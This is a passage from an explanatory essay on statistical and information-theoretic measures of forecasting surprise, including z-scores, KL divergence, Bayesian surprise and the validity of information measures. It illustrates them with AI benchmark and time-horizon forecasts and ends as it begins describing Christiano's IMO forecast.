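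Which miss is larger depends on the scale here too. Public concern came in 1.4 percentage points below its forecast, while the Cybench forecast missed by 20 points. In log-odds, the miss on public concern is larger (1.18 against 1.03) because the forecast was more than three times the outcome.

Individual intervals did worst on the revenue question, partly because the survey's starting value relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined revenue was nearer $6.4 billion. Epoch AI notes that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the later figure gives $19.2 billion, which would have reduced the miss from 0.93 doublings to 0.66. The remaining miss arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

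On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted higher scores than models achieved. Epoch AI considers their reasons mostly sound: coding suits reasoning models, companies work hard on this benchmark, and scores often climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI is slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%, but says this may be chance and concludes that forecasters as a whole shouldn't update much. The intervals support this conclusion, since 87% of them contained the outcome. But someone who gave a narrow interval around 95% would have more reason to update. People who expected machines to outdo human workers before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts, so the same score could fall well within one respondent's interval and far outside another's.

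### Why the spread of medians is not a forecast interval

A survey's headline forecast is often the median of the respondents' medians, as the AI Futures Project says of this one. The spread of those medians measures how much respondents disagree, so it shouldn't be used as the forecast's standard deviation, which should describe uncertainty about the outcome. If every respondent answered 60% but thought anything from 45% to 75% was plausible, the medians would have no spread, and a score of 61% would have an infinite z-score.

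A pooled forecast, made by averaging everyone's probabilities, includes both kinds of uncertainty. For a pooled forecast:

total variance = average individual variance + variance of the individual centres

Suppose that each respondent's forecast has a standard deviation of 13 points and that the centres of these forecasts have a standard deviation of 8. The pooled variance is the sum of the two variances, so the pooled standard deviation is √(13² + 8²), or 15.3 points. A 20-point miss then has a z-score of 1.3. Using only the standard deviation of the centres would give 2.5 and make a roughly 1-in-10 result look like one of about 1 in 160. The standard error of the median would be even worse, because it shrinks as more people answer, even if nobody becomes surer of the outcome.

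Medians can also differ because people answered with different information. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% too low among those made before o3 and around 10% too high among those made afterwards. Combining the two groups gave a nearly perfect forecast of 40%.

### Time horizons at the end of 2026

A median without an interval can be compared with an outcome, but it doesn't supply the standard deviation needed for a z-score. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel about the record 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public. METR's measured record rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open.

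That measurement was already above the public's median for December and within half an hour of the other two. More than seven months remained, so its closeness to the December forecast doesn't show that the experts were nearly right. Steady growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December would have put the record at 1.6 hours on May 8, and the measured value was nearly twice that. Converting this gap to standard deviations requires the uncertainty of the forecast for May, but the Institute's summary gives only medians for December.

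The measurement also changed the shape of any sensible forecast for December. A record can't fall, so the forecast now had a floor at 3.1 hours but no upper limit. A panelist who kept a median of 3.4 hours would have put half of the probability within 18 minutes of the floor.

The May figure is still the latest on the same set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that METR's series ended with Claude Mythos in May. By then, METR had warned that the tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

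If the panel's question depends on the old tasks and METR adds no more models, the outcome will be 3.1 hours. The experts' median would then be about 10% too high, a miss of only 0.13 doublings. This would not show that AI had progressed slightly more slowly than they expected, because the outcome would exclude any models released after METR stopped adding them. The measurements also contain errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that individual horizons are much less certain than the rate at which they double.

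### Skewed and fat-tailed forecasts

Taking logarithms doesn't make every forecast normal. The median expert on the same panel expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists. The earlier quartile is 11 years before the median and the later one is 15 years after it. Using a separate standard deviation for each side can account for this skew. On the early side it is 11/0.67, or about 16 years, which gives 2030 a z-score of −1.2 and an 11% chance of arrival by then.

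Another is to use the logarithm of the waiting time from 2026. The quartiles are 13, 24 and 39 years away, so on the log scale the forecast is skewed the other way, with the longer side towards the early dates. Fitted to the early side, this version gives 2030 a z-score of −2.0 and an outcome that early a chance of only 2.4%. Both curves match the published median and lower quartile, but three quantiles only weakly constrain the tails, where the most surprising outcomes lie.

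Forecasts can also have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme outcomes are more probable than a normal curve with the same interval would allow. A common example is Student's t distribution, which has a setting called degrees of freedom that controls the thickness of the tails. With three degrees of freedom and the same 80% interval as a normal curve, it gives these results:

| Z-score calculated from the interval | Chance of a higher outcome, normal | Chance of a higher outcome, fat-tailed |
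|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.7% |

At a z-score of 4, the result is more than 200 times as probable under the fat-tailed forecast as under the normal one. Surprisal also grows more slowly under the fat-tailed forecast, where an outcome at 4 has 6.6 bits more surprisal than one at the centre, compared with 11.5 bits more under the normal. A forecaster who reports only an 80% interval hasn't said which of the two describes her beliefs, so a z-score of 4 might mean that something almost impossible happened, or only something rare.

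Two-peaked forecasts cause a different problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks a company is equally likely to release its new model this year, which would take the record to about 80%, or to delay it, which would leave the record at about 50%. The forecast for each case has a standard deviation of 3 points. The combined forecast has a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 15.3 points. A score of 65% would have a z-score of 0, the least surprising value, but its surprisal would be high because the forecaster considered it almost impossible.

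A forecaster who has written down a full distribution can avoid some of these difficulties by finding the outcome's percentile and converting it to the matching z-score. This works on any scale, however skewed or fat-tailed the distribution is. It fails for the two-peaked forecast because 65% is also the median, so an outcome of 65% still gets a z-score of 0.

### Many benchmarks and one large miss

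Companies often report a new model's scores on many benchmarks at once, and commentators tend to discuss the most unexpected one. Suppose a forecaster has made correct normal forecasts for 20 independent benchmarks. Each score has a 95.45% chance of landing within two standard deviations of its forecast, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.9545^20, or about 39%. That leaves a 61% chance that at least one falls outside. In a typical batch of 20, the largest miss has a z-score of about ±2.1. To keep the chance of a false alarm across the batch at 5%, the forecaster would have to ignore any miss within about three standard deviations.

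The same caution applies to Cybench, which stands out partly because it was the worst miss of the survey's five benchmarks. If all five forecast distributions were correct and the outcomes independent, the chance of at least one miss as large as the invented forecaster's log-odds z-score of 1.7 would be about 36%.

Benchmarks are rarely independent, however, so a model that does better than expected on one will tend to do so on the others. The next table assumes that the forecast errors on each pair of the 20 benchmarks have the same correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always move together:

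| Correlation between errors | Chance of at least one miss beyond two standard deviations | Average number of such misses when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 4.6% | 20 |

Batches average 0.9 large misses whatever the correlation. Correlation makes large misses cluster, so fewer batches have any, but those that do have more of them. Someone who treats five large misses in one release as independent will therefore greatly overstate how improbable the release was.

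Correlation matters even more when every score is slightly high. Suppose all 20 benchmarks have a z-score of 1, which is unremarkable for any one of them. If the errors were independent, the average of the 20 z-scores would have a standard deviation of 0.22, so an average of 1 would be 4.5 standard deviations above the forecast. With a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard deviation of 0.9, so the same results are only 1.1 standard deviations above the forecast.

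## Bayesian surprise and other measures of how far a belief moved

Unlike surprisal and the z-score, Bayesian surprise requires both the forecaster's prior and posterior. It compares them using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*.

### KL divergence

If p and q are two distributions over the same hypotheses, the KL divergence of p from q is:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between each hypothesis's two probabilities, then averages these logarithms using p as the weights. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Bayesian surprise* is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, with the posterior as p.

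The forecaster in the earlier example gave 80% to fast progress and 20% to slow progress. When the new model failed its benchmark, these became 33% and 67%. Fast progress became 2.4 times less probable, a change of −1.26 bits, and slow progress became 3.3 times more probable, a change of +1.74 bits. Weighting each change by the posterior gives her Bayesian surprise:

0.333 × (−1.26) + 0.667 × 1.74 = 0.74 bits

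A pass would have raised her probability from 80% to 83%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.004 bits. If a failure had been 6% likely under both hypotheses, its Bayesian surprise would have been zero, even though its surprisal would have been 4.06 bits.

Bayesian surprise is also the extra log loss she would expect from ignoring the result. Suppose that after the failure she has to announce a probability that progress is fast, and her forecast is scored by log loss once the truth is known. Under her new beliefs, her expected loss would be 0.74 bits higher if she kept announcing 80% than if she announced 33%.

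Bayesian surprise can also measure the two reactions to METR's hypothetical news about month-long research projects. If a single person made the superforecasters' move from 8% to 18%, the surprise would be 0.07 bits. The experts' move from 20% to 20.5% would be about 0.0001 bits on the same basis.

### From television static to eye movements

Bayesian surprise was developed partly to address a puzzle about television. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the information in a message is its surprisal. Baldi (2002) points out in *A Computational Theory of Surprise* that, by this standard, the random dots on a television with no signal, though the most boring thing to watch, carry more information than any programme, because each exact pattern of dots is extremely improbable.

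Baldi proposed measuring the change in the viewer's beliefs instead. When the dots first appear, her beliefs change a great deal, because she was expecting a programme and now has to consider causes such as a storm or an earthquake. Within a few seconds she expects more dots. Each new frame still contains megabytes of information in Shannon's sense, but it leaves her beliefs almost unchanged, so its Bayesian surprise is close to zero. Baldi shows that in simple models of learning, the surprise from each new observation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far.

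Baldi then worked with Laurent Itti, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, to test whether surprise attracts people's gaze. They described their experiment in a 2005 conference paper, *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, and in a 2009 journal article with the same title. They used 50 clips of crowded outdoor scenes, video games, news, sport and advertisements, lasting about 25 minutes in total. Eight people took part, with four watching each clip while a device tracked their right eye. The device recorded 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes from one point to another.

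A computer program calculated how surprising each part of the picture was at each moment. It passed every patch of the image through 72 simulated detectors of features such as colour, orientation and movement, then measured how far the new frame shifted the probabilities of simple models of that patch. About 72% of the saccades went to places with above-average surprise. This rose to 76% for places that two viewers chose at the same time, 80% for three and 84% for all four. Itti and Baldi say that high surprise was confined to a few places on the screen, so a random glance would probably have landed on an above-average spot less than half the time.

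Surprise also separated the viewers' targets from random points better than five other measures. It scored nearly 20% higher than the next best, which measured how much each place stood out. A light that keeps blinking against a still background always stands out, but it is surprising only for a moment.

This is good evidence about where people look, but weaker evidence about how they revise their opinions, because the program had no model of what the viewers believed about the news or the game. Attention also doesn't always increase with surprise. In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (2022), Wu, Blanchard and colleagues found that rhesus monkeys, like people, attended most to moderately surprising events. Forecasters can use the definition of Bayesian surprise whether or not it predicts attention, because it requires only their own probabilities.

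### Bayesian surprise among the 18 definitions

Modirshanechi and colleagues compare 18 definitions of surprise, which are versions of ten measures, and sort the measures into four categories. *Prediction surprise* measures how unexpected an observation was. It includes surprisal and the absolute and squared errors that z-scores depend on. *Change-point detection surprise* measures whether the world seems to have changed. It divides the probability of the observation under the observer's original beliefs by its probability under her current ones. A high ratio suggests that what she has learned since then no longer applies.

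*Confidence-correction surprise* accounts for how sure the observer was, and *information gain surprise*, which includes Bayesian surprise, measures how much the observer learned. Neuroscientists had previously used only two categories, "puzzlement" and "enlightenment", and information gain surprise is the new name for enlightenment.

Two of the less familiar measures are closely related to Bayesian surprise. Postdictive surprise is the KL divergence between the observer's predictions of the next observation before and after the update. Confidence-corrected surprise compares the observer's current belief with the posterior that someone with a flat prior would reach from the same observation.

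Modirshanechi and colleagues also ask when two measures always rank observations in the same order, because no experiment could then show which one the brain uses. Squared error and surprisal always give the same ranking when forecasts are bell curves of a fixed width. Bayesian surprise can rank observations differently from surprisal, although an identity relates the two through the observation's surprisal under each hypothesis.

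### Units and hypotheses

Changing the outcome's units doesn't affect Bayesian surprise. Reporting a score as 0.60 instead of 60%, or a time horizon in doublings instead of hours, multiplies the outcome's probability density by the same factor under every hypothesis, so the likelihood ratios and the posterior stay the same. Changing the units of the hypotheses, for instance by describing a model's true ability in doublings instead of hours, has no effect either. Reporting an extra decimal place adds 3.3 bits to every surprisal but hardly changes Bayesian surprise, unless the extra digit helps to distinguish the hypotheses.

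Bayesian surprise can depend heavily on which hypotheses the forecaster lists. Her 1,000 imagined situations included 800 with fast progress, and the model failed in 20 of those. Suppose the company had botched its training run in all 20. Suppose also that she lists "fast progress, botched run" as a separate hypothesis, with a prior of 2%. A failure raises the probability of this hypothesis to 33% and that of slow progress from 20% to 67%, and it rules out fast progress with a normal run. Her Bayesian surprise is now 2.5 bits instead of 0.74, although her total probability for fast progress still falls from 80% to 33%.

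If she also divided slow progress into cases where the model would certainly pass and cases where it would certainly fail, her Bayesian surprise would rise to 4.06 bits, the same as the surprisal. Dividing hypotheses more finely never reduces Bayesian surprise, so two people's values are comparable only if they used the same list of hypotheses, preferably one they fixed before the release.

The list also matters for an objection to Bayesian surprise. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2026), a paper about autonomous systems, argues that the measure makes observers "stubborn" as evidence accumulates. Its example is Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lasted unusually long before decaying. A single such particle would barely have changed physicists' beliefs about how long particles last, so its Bayesian surprise would have been small.

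This is correct if the only hypotheses are about typical lifetimes. But if a physicist also gave some probability to an undiscovered kind of quark, the J particle could make that hypothesis much more probable, and the particle did turn out to contain a new quark. The example is therefore better evidence that the list of hypotheses was too short than that the measure was wrong.

### The two directions

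KL divergence is not symmetric. For the failed benchmark, the divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.74 bits, but the divergence of the prior from the posterior is 0.66 bits. The first averages over the posterior, so it gives more weight than the second to hypotheses that have gained probability.

Authors use the name "Bayesian surprise" for both directions of the divergence. Baldi defined it in 2002 as the divergence of the prior from the posterior. Modirshanechi and colleagues use the same definition, as does *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016), which introduced confidence-corrected surprise. Itti and Baldi use the divergence of the posterior from the prior. *Mutual Information Surprise* does too, but credits the formula to Baldi's 2002 paper, which uses the opposite direction.

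The lack of symmetry, which Baldi thought rarely matters, does matter when an outcome rules out a hypothesis. Suppose the benchmark failure had been impossible under fast progress, so that it lowered the forecaster's probability of fast progress from 80% to 0%. The posterior would diverge from the prior by 2.3 bits, but the prior would diverge from the posterior by an infinite amount. If the outcome instead ruled out a hypothesis that had a probability of one in a million and left the relative odds of the others unchanged, the first divergence would be about a millionth of a bit and the second would still be infinite.

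The divergence of the posterior from the prior is infinite only if the posterior gives some probability to a hypothesis with a prior of zero. Updating by Bayes' theorem never does this, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. But people do it whenever a result makes them think of an explanation they hadn't considered.

### Two updates, seven measures

The simplest alternative to KL divergence for measuring a change of belief is the change in probability. With more than two hypotheses, statisticians use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, ½ Σ|p − q|. It equals the largest change in the probability of any claim whose truth depends only on which hypothesis is true, such as "progress is fast or moderate".

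The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, or *weight of evidence*, measures the change in log-odds. Its sign shows which hypothesis the outcome favoured. With more than two hypotheses, each pair has its own ratio, so no single number describes the whole update.

The *Hellinger distance* is √(1 − Σ√(pq)). The *Jensen-Shannon distance* is the square root of the mean KL divergence of the two distributions from their average. Both distances are symmetric and cannot exceed 1.

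The last alternative comes from economics. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) suggest that people enjoy sport and mystery novels partly because their beliefs about the ending keep changing. They base surprise on the sum of the squared changes in probability, Σ(p − q)². Their main version takes the square root, which gives the *Euclidean*, or straight-line, distance between the beliefs before and after. They illustrate this with the 2011 US Open tennis semifinals. A spectator's beliefs swung widely when Federer had match points against Djoković but lost, and moved less when Nadal dominated Murray from the start.

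To see how much the choice matters, consider two updates. One forecaster raises the probability of some hypothesis from 1% to 4%, and another raises hers from 50% to 70%:

| Measure | 1% to 4% | 50% to 70% | Second column divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, posterior from prior (bits) | 0.037 | 0.119 | 3.2 |
| KL divergence, prior from posterior (bits) | 0.024 | 0.126 | 5.3 |
| Change in probability (percentage points) | 3 | 20 | 6.7 |
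| Log likelihood ratio (bits) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.072 | 0.145 | 2.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.084 | 0.174 | 2.1 |
| Squared distance | 0.0018 | 0.08 | 44 |

The move from 50% to 70% is larger than the move from 1% to 4% by every measure except the log likelihood ratio. Going from 1% to 4% multiplies the odds by 4.1, while going from 50% to 70% multiplies them by only 2.3. The stronger evidence produces a smaller Bayesian surprise because the alternative still has 96% of the posterior probability, and its probability has hardly changed.

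So "a small update" is ambiguous unless the speaker names a measure, especially for forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose someone accepts the expert medians that the Forecasting Research Institute collected for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 (0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid). If she went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress, her Bayesian surprise about whether a catastrophe will happen would be only 0.02 bits. But her log-odds of a catastrophe would rise by 3.7 bits, and her expected number of deaths from one would rise 12.5-fold.

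### Decisions and cut-offs

One way to choose between the measures is to ask what someone would do differently after the update. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, start from a choice between acting, which is best if the probability of an event is above a cut-off, and doing nothing, which is best if it is below.

Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe and costs 2% of the damage the catastrophe would do. It is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above 2%. Someone whose estimate rises from 1% to 4% now buys it and, by her new beliefs, gains 2% of the damage on average (4% − 2%). Someone whose estimate rises from 50% to 70% gains nothing from the news, because she would have bought the precaution anyway. If the precaution instead costs 60% of the damage, the move from 50% to 70% is worth 10% of the damage and the move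 from 1% to 4% is worth nothing.

A forecaster may not know which cut-offs her readers face, but she can average the value of the news over many of them. If cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average value is half the square of the change in probability. Squared distance therefore suits a mix of decisions in which extreme cut-offs are no more common than moderate ones.

KL divergence results from a different weighting. If a cut-off r has a weight of 1/(r(1 − r)), the total value of moving from a prior q to a posterior p is:

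∫ (p − r) / (r(1 − r)) dr = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The integral runs from q to p, and the right-hand side is the KL divergence in nats. A cut-off near 2% has about 13 times the weight of one near 50%. KL divergence therefore suits rare catastrophes better than squared distance does, because people often take precautions against them at low probabilities. No real set of decisions could have exactly these weights, because their total is infinite.

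KL divergence also suits anyone who will be scored by log loss or make repeated bets. *The Appeal of Information Transactions* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2012) uses relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, to calculate how attractive a purchase of information is to investors.

The plain change in probability is a suitable measure when a cost is proportional to the probability. For example, an insurer's break-even premium rises by 3% of the insured sum if the risk goes from 1% to 4%, and by 20% of the insured sum if the risk goes from 50% to 70%.

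The log likelihood ratio is the best measure to publish for readers with different priors, because each can add it to their own log-odds. It also shows how much closer the news has brought someone to a distant cut-off. A regulator who starts at 1% and will act only above 50% needs 6.6 bits of evidence to reach that cut-off. News that raises her probability to 4% supplies 2.0 of those bits, even though its Bayesian surprise is only 0.04 bits.

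Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon distances are more useful for comparing two forecasters than for measuring an update. Both are symmetric, which suits this comparison because neither forecaster's beliefs are the prior for the other's. They also remain finite when one forecaster rules out an outcome that the other considers possible.

### Frankel and Kamenica's conditions

Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information *valid* if it equals the value of the news in at least one decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

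1. News that leaves beliefs unchanged contains no information.
2. No news contains a negative amount of information.
3. If someone will receive two pieces of news, the expected total amount of information is the same whichever arrives first.

The second condition excludes the fall in the entropy of a person's beliefs as a measure. When the benchmark failure lowered the forecaster's probability from 80% to 33%, she became less sure, and the entropy of her beliefs rose from 0.72 to 0.92 bits. By this measure she would have learned −0.2 bits. Baldi rejected the difference in entropies for the same reason. The log likelihood ratio also fails this condition, since it is negative when evidence counts against a hypothesis.

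The third condition is harder to check by eye, so an example helps. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a probability of 50%. A company's full report on its new model will take her to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances. A leak of some of the results would first take her to 70% or 30%. From 70%, the full report has a 5/6 chance of taking her to 80% and a 1/6 chance of taking her to 20%, and from 30% the chances are reversed. If she reads the full report first, the leak adds nothing. The expected totals are:

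| Measure | Report, then leak | Leak, then report |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability (percentage points) | 30 | 36.7 |
| Size of the log likelihood ratio (bits) | 2 | 2.4 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.227 | 0.275 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.270 | 0.329 |
| KL divergence, prior from posterior (bits) | 0.322 | 0.300 |
| KL divergence, posterior from prior (bits) | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Squared distance | 0.18 | 0.18 |

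Only the last two measures give the same total in both orders. The first four fail because they behave like distances on a map, where a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. Mathematicians call anything with the properties of such a distance a *metric*, and Frankel and Kamenica prove that no metric can be a valid measure of information. This also excludes Euclidean distance.

A quick test for a smooth measure that satisfies the first condition is to differentiate it twice with respect to the posterior. If the result contains the prior, the measure fails the third condition. For two hypotheses, let p be the posterior probability of one of them and q its prior probability. The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior gives 1/(p(1 − p)) in nats, and the squared distance gives 4, so both pass. Reversing the KL divergence gives q/p² + (1 − q)/(1 − p)², which contains q, so it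 fails. Squaring the Hellinger or Jensen-Shannon distance doesn't make it valid, because the squared versions also fail this test.

The third condition applies only to averages. In a single case, a forecaster's probability might fall from 80% to 33% after one result and return to 80% after the next. Her two Bayesian surprises add up to 1.4 bits, even though her probability ends where it began. Frankel and Kamenica point out that if the totals had to match in every case, only a measure that always equals zero could satisfy all the conditions.

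The conditions also matter when someone pays for information. If a client paid an evaluator for each percentage point by which her findings moved the client's beliefs, the evaluator would earn more on average by revealing part of her findings first (36.7 points in the example) than by giving the full report immediately (30 points). Frankel and Kamenica prove that, among payment schemes that never charge the seller and pay nothing for news that changes no beliefs, the valid measures are exactly the ones that never reward a delay.

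An invalid measure can still suit another purpose. Euclidean distance is a reasonable choice for Ely and colleagues, because a novelist may want to reveal the murderer in stages so that the detours add to the reader's total surprise. The log likelihood ratio remains a good measure of how strong the evidence is, but not of what the news is worth to the person who receives it. Even a valid measure gives the value of each piece of news only in isolation. Two reports that would each leave a decision unchanged could change it together, so the value of either depends on whether the other is available.

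Any measure of uncertainty that is concave and equals zero at certainty yields a valid measure of how far a belief moved. Entropy yields KL divergence, for example, and variance yields squared distance. Many measures are therefore valid, so validity alone doesn't determine which one to use. Itti and Baldi describe their definition as the only consistent one, which is too strong by this standard. Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, call the dependence on the choice of measure "measure sensitivity" and argue that it prevents divergence from giving definitive answers to questions about information.

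Being able to choose among valid measures is useful when the main concern is an unlikely catastrophe. Frankel and Kamenica describe a family of valid measures that give a cut-off r the weight (r(1 − r))^γ, for any γ above −2. Squared distance corresponds to γ = 0 and KL divergence to γ = −1. With γ = −1.5, a cut-off near 2% has about 46 times the weight of one near 50%. The move from 1% to 4% then measures 0.205 and the move from 50% to 70% measures 0.167, so a valid measure can also rank the first move as the larger update.

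## How surprisal splits into an update and a remainder

When the new model failed its benchmark, the forecaster's surprisal was 4.06 bits, but her Bayesian surprise was 0.74 bits. Bayes' theorem accounts exactly for the remaining 3.32 bits.

### The derivation

Write x for the outcome and h for a hypothesis. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of h:

p(h|x) = p(h) × p(x|h) / p(x)

Here p(h) is the prior, p(x|h) is the likelihood and p(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. Dividing both sides by p(h) and taking logarithms gives:

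log₂ [p(h|x) / p(h)] = log₂ p(x|h) − log₂ p(x)

The surprisal is −log₂ p(x), so moving it to one side gives:

−log₂ p(x) = log₂ [p(h|x) / p(h)] − log₂ p(x|h)

The first term on the right is the change in the hypothesis's log probability. The second is the surprisal that the outcome would have had if the forecaster had been sure of that hypothesis. They add up to the same total for every hypothesis, as the failed benchmark shows:

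| | Change in log probability (bits) | Surprisal under the hypothesis (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress (posterior 33%) | −1.26 | 5.32 | 4.06 |
| Slow progress (posterior 67%) | +1.74 | 2.32 | 4.06 |
| Average, weighted by the posterior | 0.74 | 3.32 | 4.06 |

The last row is the final step of the derivation. Averaging over the posterior leaves the surprisal as it was, because it is the same for every hypothesis, and turns the first term into the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior:

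surprisal = D(posterior‖prior) + Σ p(h|x) × (−log₂ p(x|h))

The second term, the *remainder*, is the outcome's average surprisal under the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. It measures how improbable the outcome still looks after the forecaster has used it to update her beliefs about the hypotheses. Even if the forecaster had been certain of slow progress, a failure would have had a surprisal of 2.32 bits.

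Cosmologists use the same equation to compare models of the universe. They call the logarithm of p(x) the log-evidence. *Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification* (2026) writes it as the model's fit to the data minus an "Occam penalty", first for each setting of the model's parameters and then averaged over the posterior. The averaged penalty is the KL divergence. David MacKay argued in the 1990s that log-evidence has roughly this form, and *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection* (2019) shows that the equality is exact and completely general. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence for the Normal-Gamma Distribution* (2016) calls the two parts accuracy and complexity.

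A large update counts against a model in model comparison and against a forecaster scored by log loss. If two forecasters agree on the likelihoods and reach the same posterior after a release, their remainders are equal, so any difference between their log losses comes entirely from the sizes of their updates.

### The update cannot exceed the surprisal

If the possible outcomes are discrete, such as pass and fail or a list of score ranges, no likelihood can be greater than 1. The surprisal under each hypothesis is then at least zero, and so is the remainder, so the update can't be larger than the surprisal. The update equals the surprisal only if the outcome was certain under every hypothesis it doesn't rule out.

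A large update therefore requires a large surprisal, but an outcome with a large surprisal can cause little or no update. If the forecaster had thought a failure 6% likely under both hypotheses, the whole 4.06 bits would have been remainder.

The line before the averaging gives a stricter limit. No hypothesis can gain more bits than the surprisal, so an outcome with a probability of one third can at most triple the probability of any hypothesis. We can use this to check commentary. Suppose a commentator gave a strong release a 90% chance and, after it happened, said it had raised his probability of fast progress from 20% to 60%. His update is 0.55 bits and his surprisal is 0.15 bits, so he can't have reached 60% by applying Bayes' theorem to that result alone. Perhaps he didn't really expect the release to be strong, or something else about it changed his mind.

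The bound fails if the log loss is computed from a probability density, because that log loss can be negative, while an update is never negative. Dividing the outcomes into bins in advance restores the bound.

### The other direction

Averaging over the prior instead of the posterior gives a companion identity for the reverse KL divergence, which is the one that Modirshanechi and colleagues call Bayesian surprise:

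D(prior‖posterior) = Σ p(h) × (−log₂ p(x|h)) − surprisal

The prior-weighted average surprisal of the failed benchmark under the two hypotheses is 0.8 × 5.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 4.72 bits. Subtracting 4.06 leaves 0.66 bits.

This is Remark 2 of their taxonomy, a special case of Proposition 8, which also covers a world that may change abruptly between observations. If such a change is possible, the belief used in the average is a mixture of the observer's current belief and her initial one.

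Surprisal has a minus sign in this identity, so Bayesian surprise would fall if surprisal could rise while the likelihoods stayed fixed on average. Surprisal is also no longer an upper bound on Bayesian surprise, because the reverse divergence is infinite whenever an outcome rules out a hypothesis.

### The update to expect

Before the release, the forecaster can work out how large an update to expect. A pass would give an update of 0.004 bits and a failure 0.74 bits, so the average is:

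0.94 × 0.004 + 0.06 × 0.74 = 0.048 bits

This average is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the hypotheses. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes it as the KL divergence between one variable's distribution with and without knowledge of the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the benchmark result is expected to reduce uncertainty about the pace of progress as much as learning the pace would reduce uncertainty about the result.

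Averaging the identity over the possible outcomes splits the entropy of the forecast in the same way as it splits surprisal:

entropy of forecast = mutual information + average remainder

For the forecaster, the split is 0.327 = 0.048 + 0.279. She expects about 15% of her surprisal to be an update about the pace of progress. The rest is the uncertainty she would still have about the benchmark if she knew that pace.

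Mutual information is also the average fall in the entropy of her beliefs. That entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.92 bits after a failure but falls to 0.66 bits after a pass, and passes are much more common. The reverse divergence does not have this property, and its average here, 0.044 bits, differs from the mutual information.

The average remainder can't be negative, so a forecaster can't expect to learn more from the answer to a question than the entropy of her forecast. For a yes/no question, that limit is at most 1 bit, and it is 0.40 bits when the forecast is 8%.

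### Merging hypotheses

The forecaster's update was 0.74 bits when she considered only fast and slow progress, but 2.5 bits when she listed a botched training run as a separate form of fast progress. The surprisal was 4.06 bits in both cases. Merging the two kinds of fast progress therefore moved 1.77 bits from the update to the remainder.

Those 1.77 bits are what she learned about which kind of fast progress to believe in. Before the release, a botched run accounted for 2.5% of her probability for fast progress, and afterwards it accounted for all of it, a change of 5.32 bits. Fast progress as a whole had a posterior of one third, and a third of 5.32 is 1.77. In general:

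update on the full list = update on the merged list + average update within the merged groups

The average weights each group by its posterior probability. KL divergence is never negative, so merging hypotheses can't increase the update. The update stays the same if the outcome doesn't change the relative odds of the hypotheses within any group.

The same rule covers a later event that the hypotheses make more or less likely but don't determine. If the outcome is connected to the event only through the hypotheses, the update about the event is never larger than the update about the hypotheses. Mathematicians call this the *data processing inequality*. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves it for a family of divergences.

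The inequality is also a reason to prefer KL divergence to the other measures that Frankel and Kamenica call valid. Suppose that three hypotheses have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, and that news changes these to 40%, 40% and 20%. The squared distance is 0.06. If the first two hypotheses are merged, their combined probability goes from 60% to 80% and the squared distance rises to 0.08, as if the news were more informative about the less detailed question. KL divergence is 0.13 bits in both cases. *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (2025) reports a theorem that, when there are three or more hypotheses, KL divergence and its multiples are the only Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared distance, that never rise when hypotheses are merged.

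### Christiano's forecast of an Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did something forecasters rarely do in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a blog post of February 2022: he said in advance how a result would change his mind. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% of contestants win gold. In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky in November 2021, Christiano had given an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold standard at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

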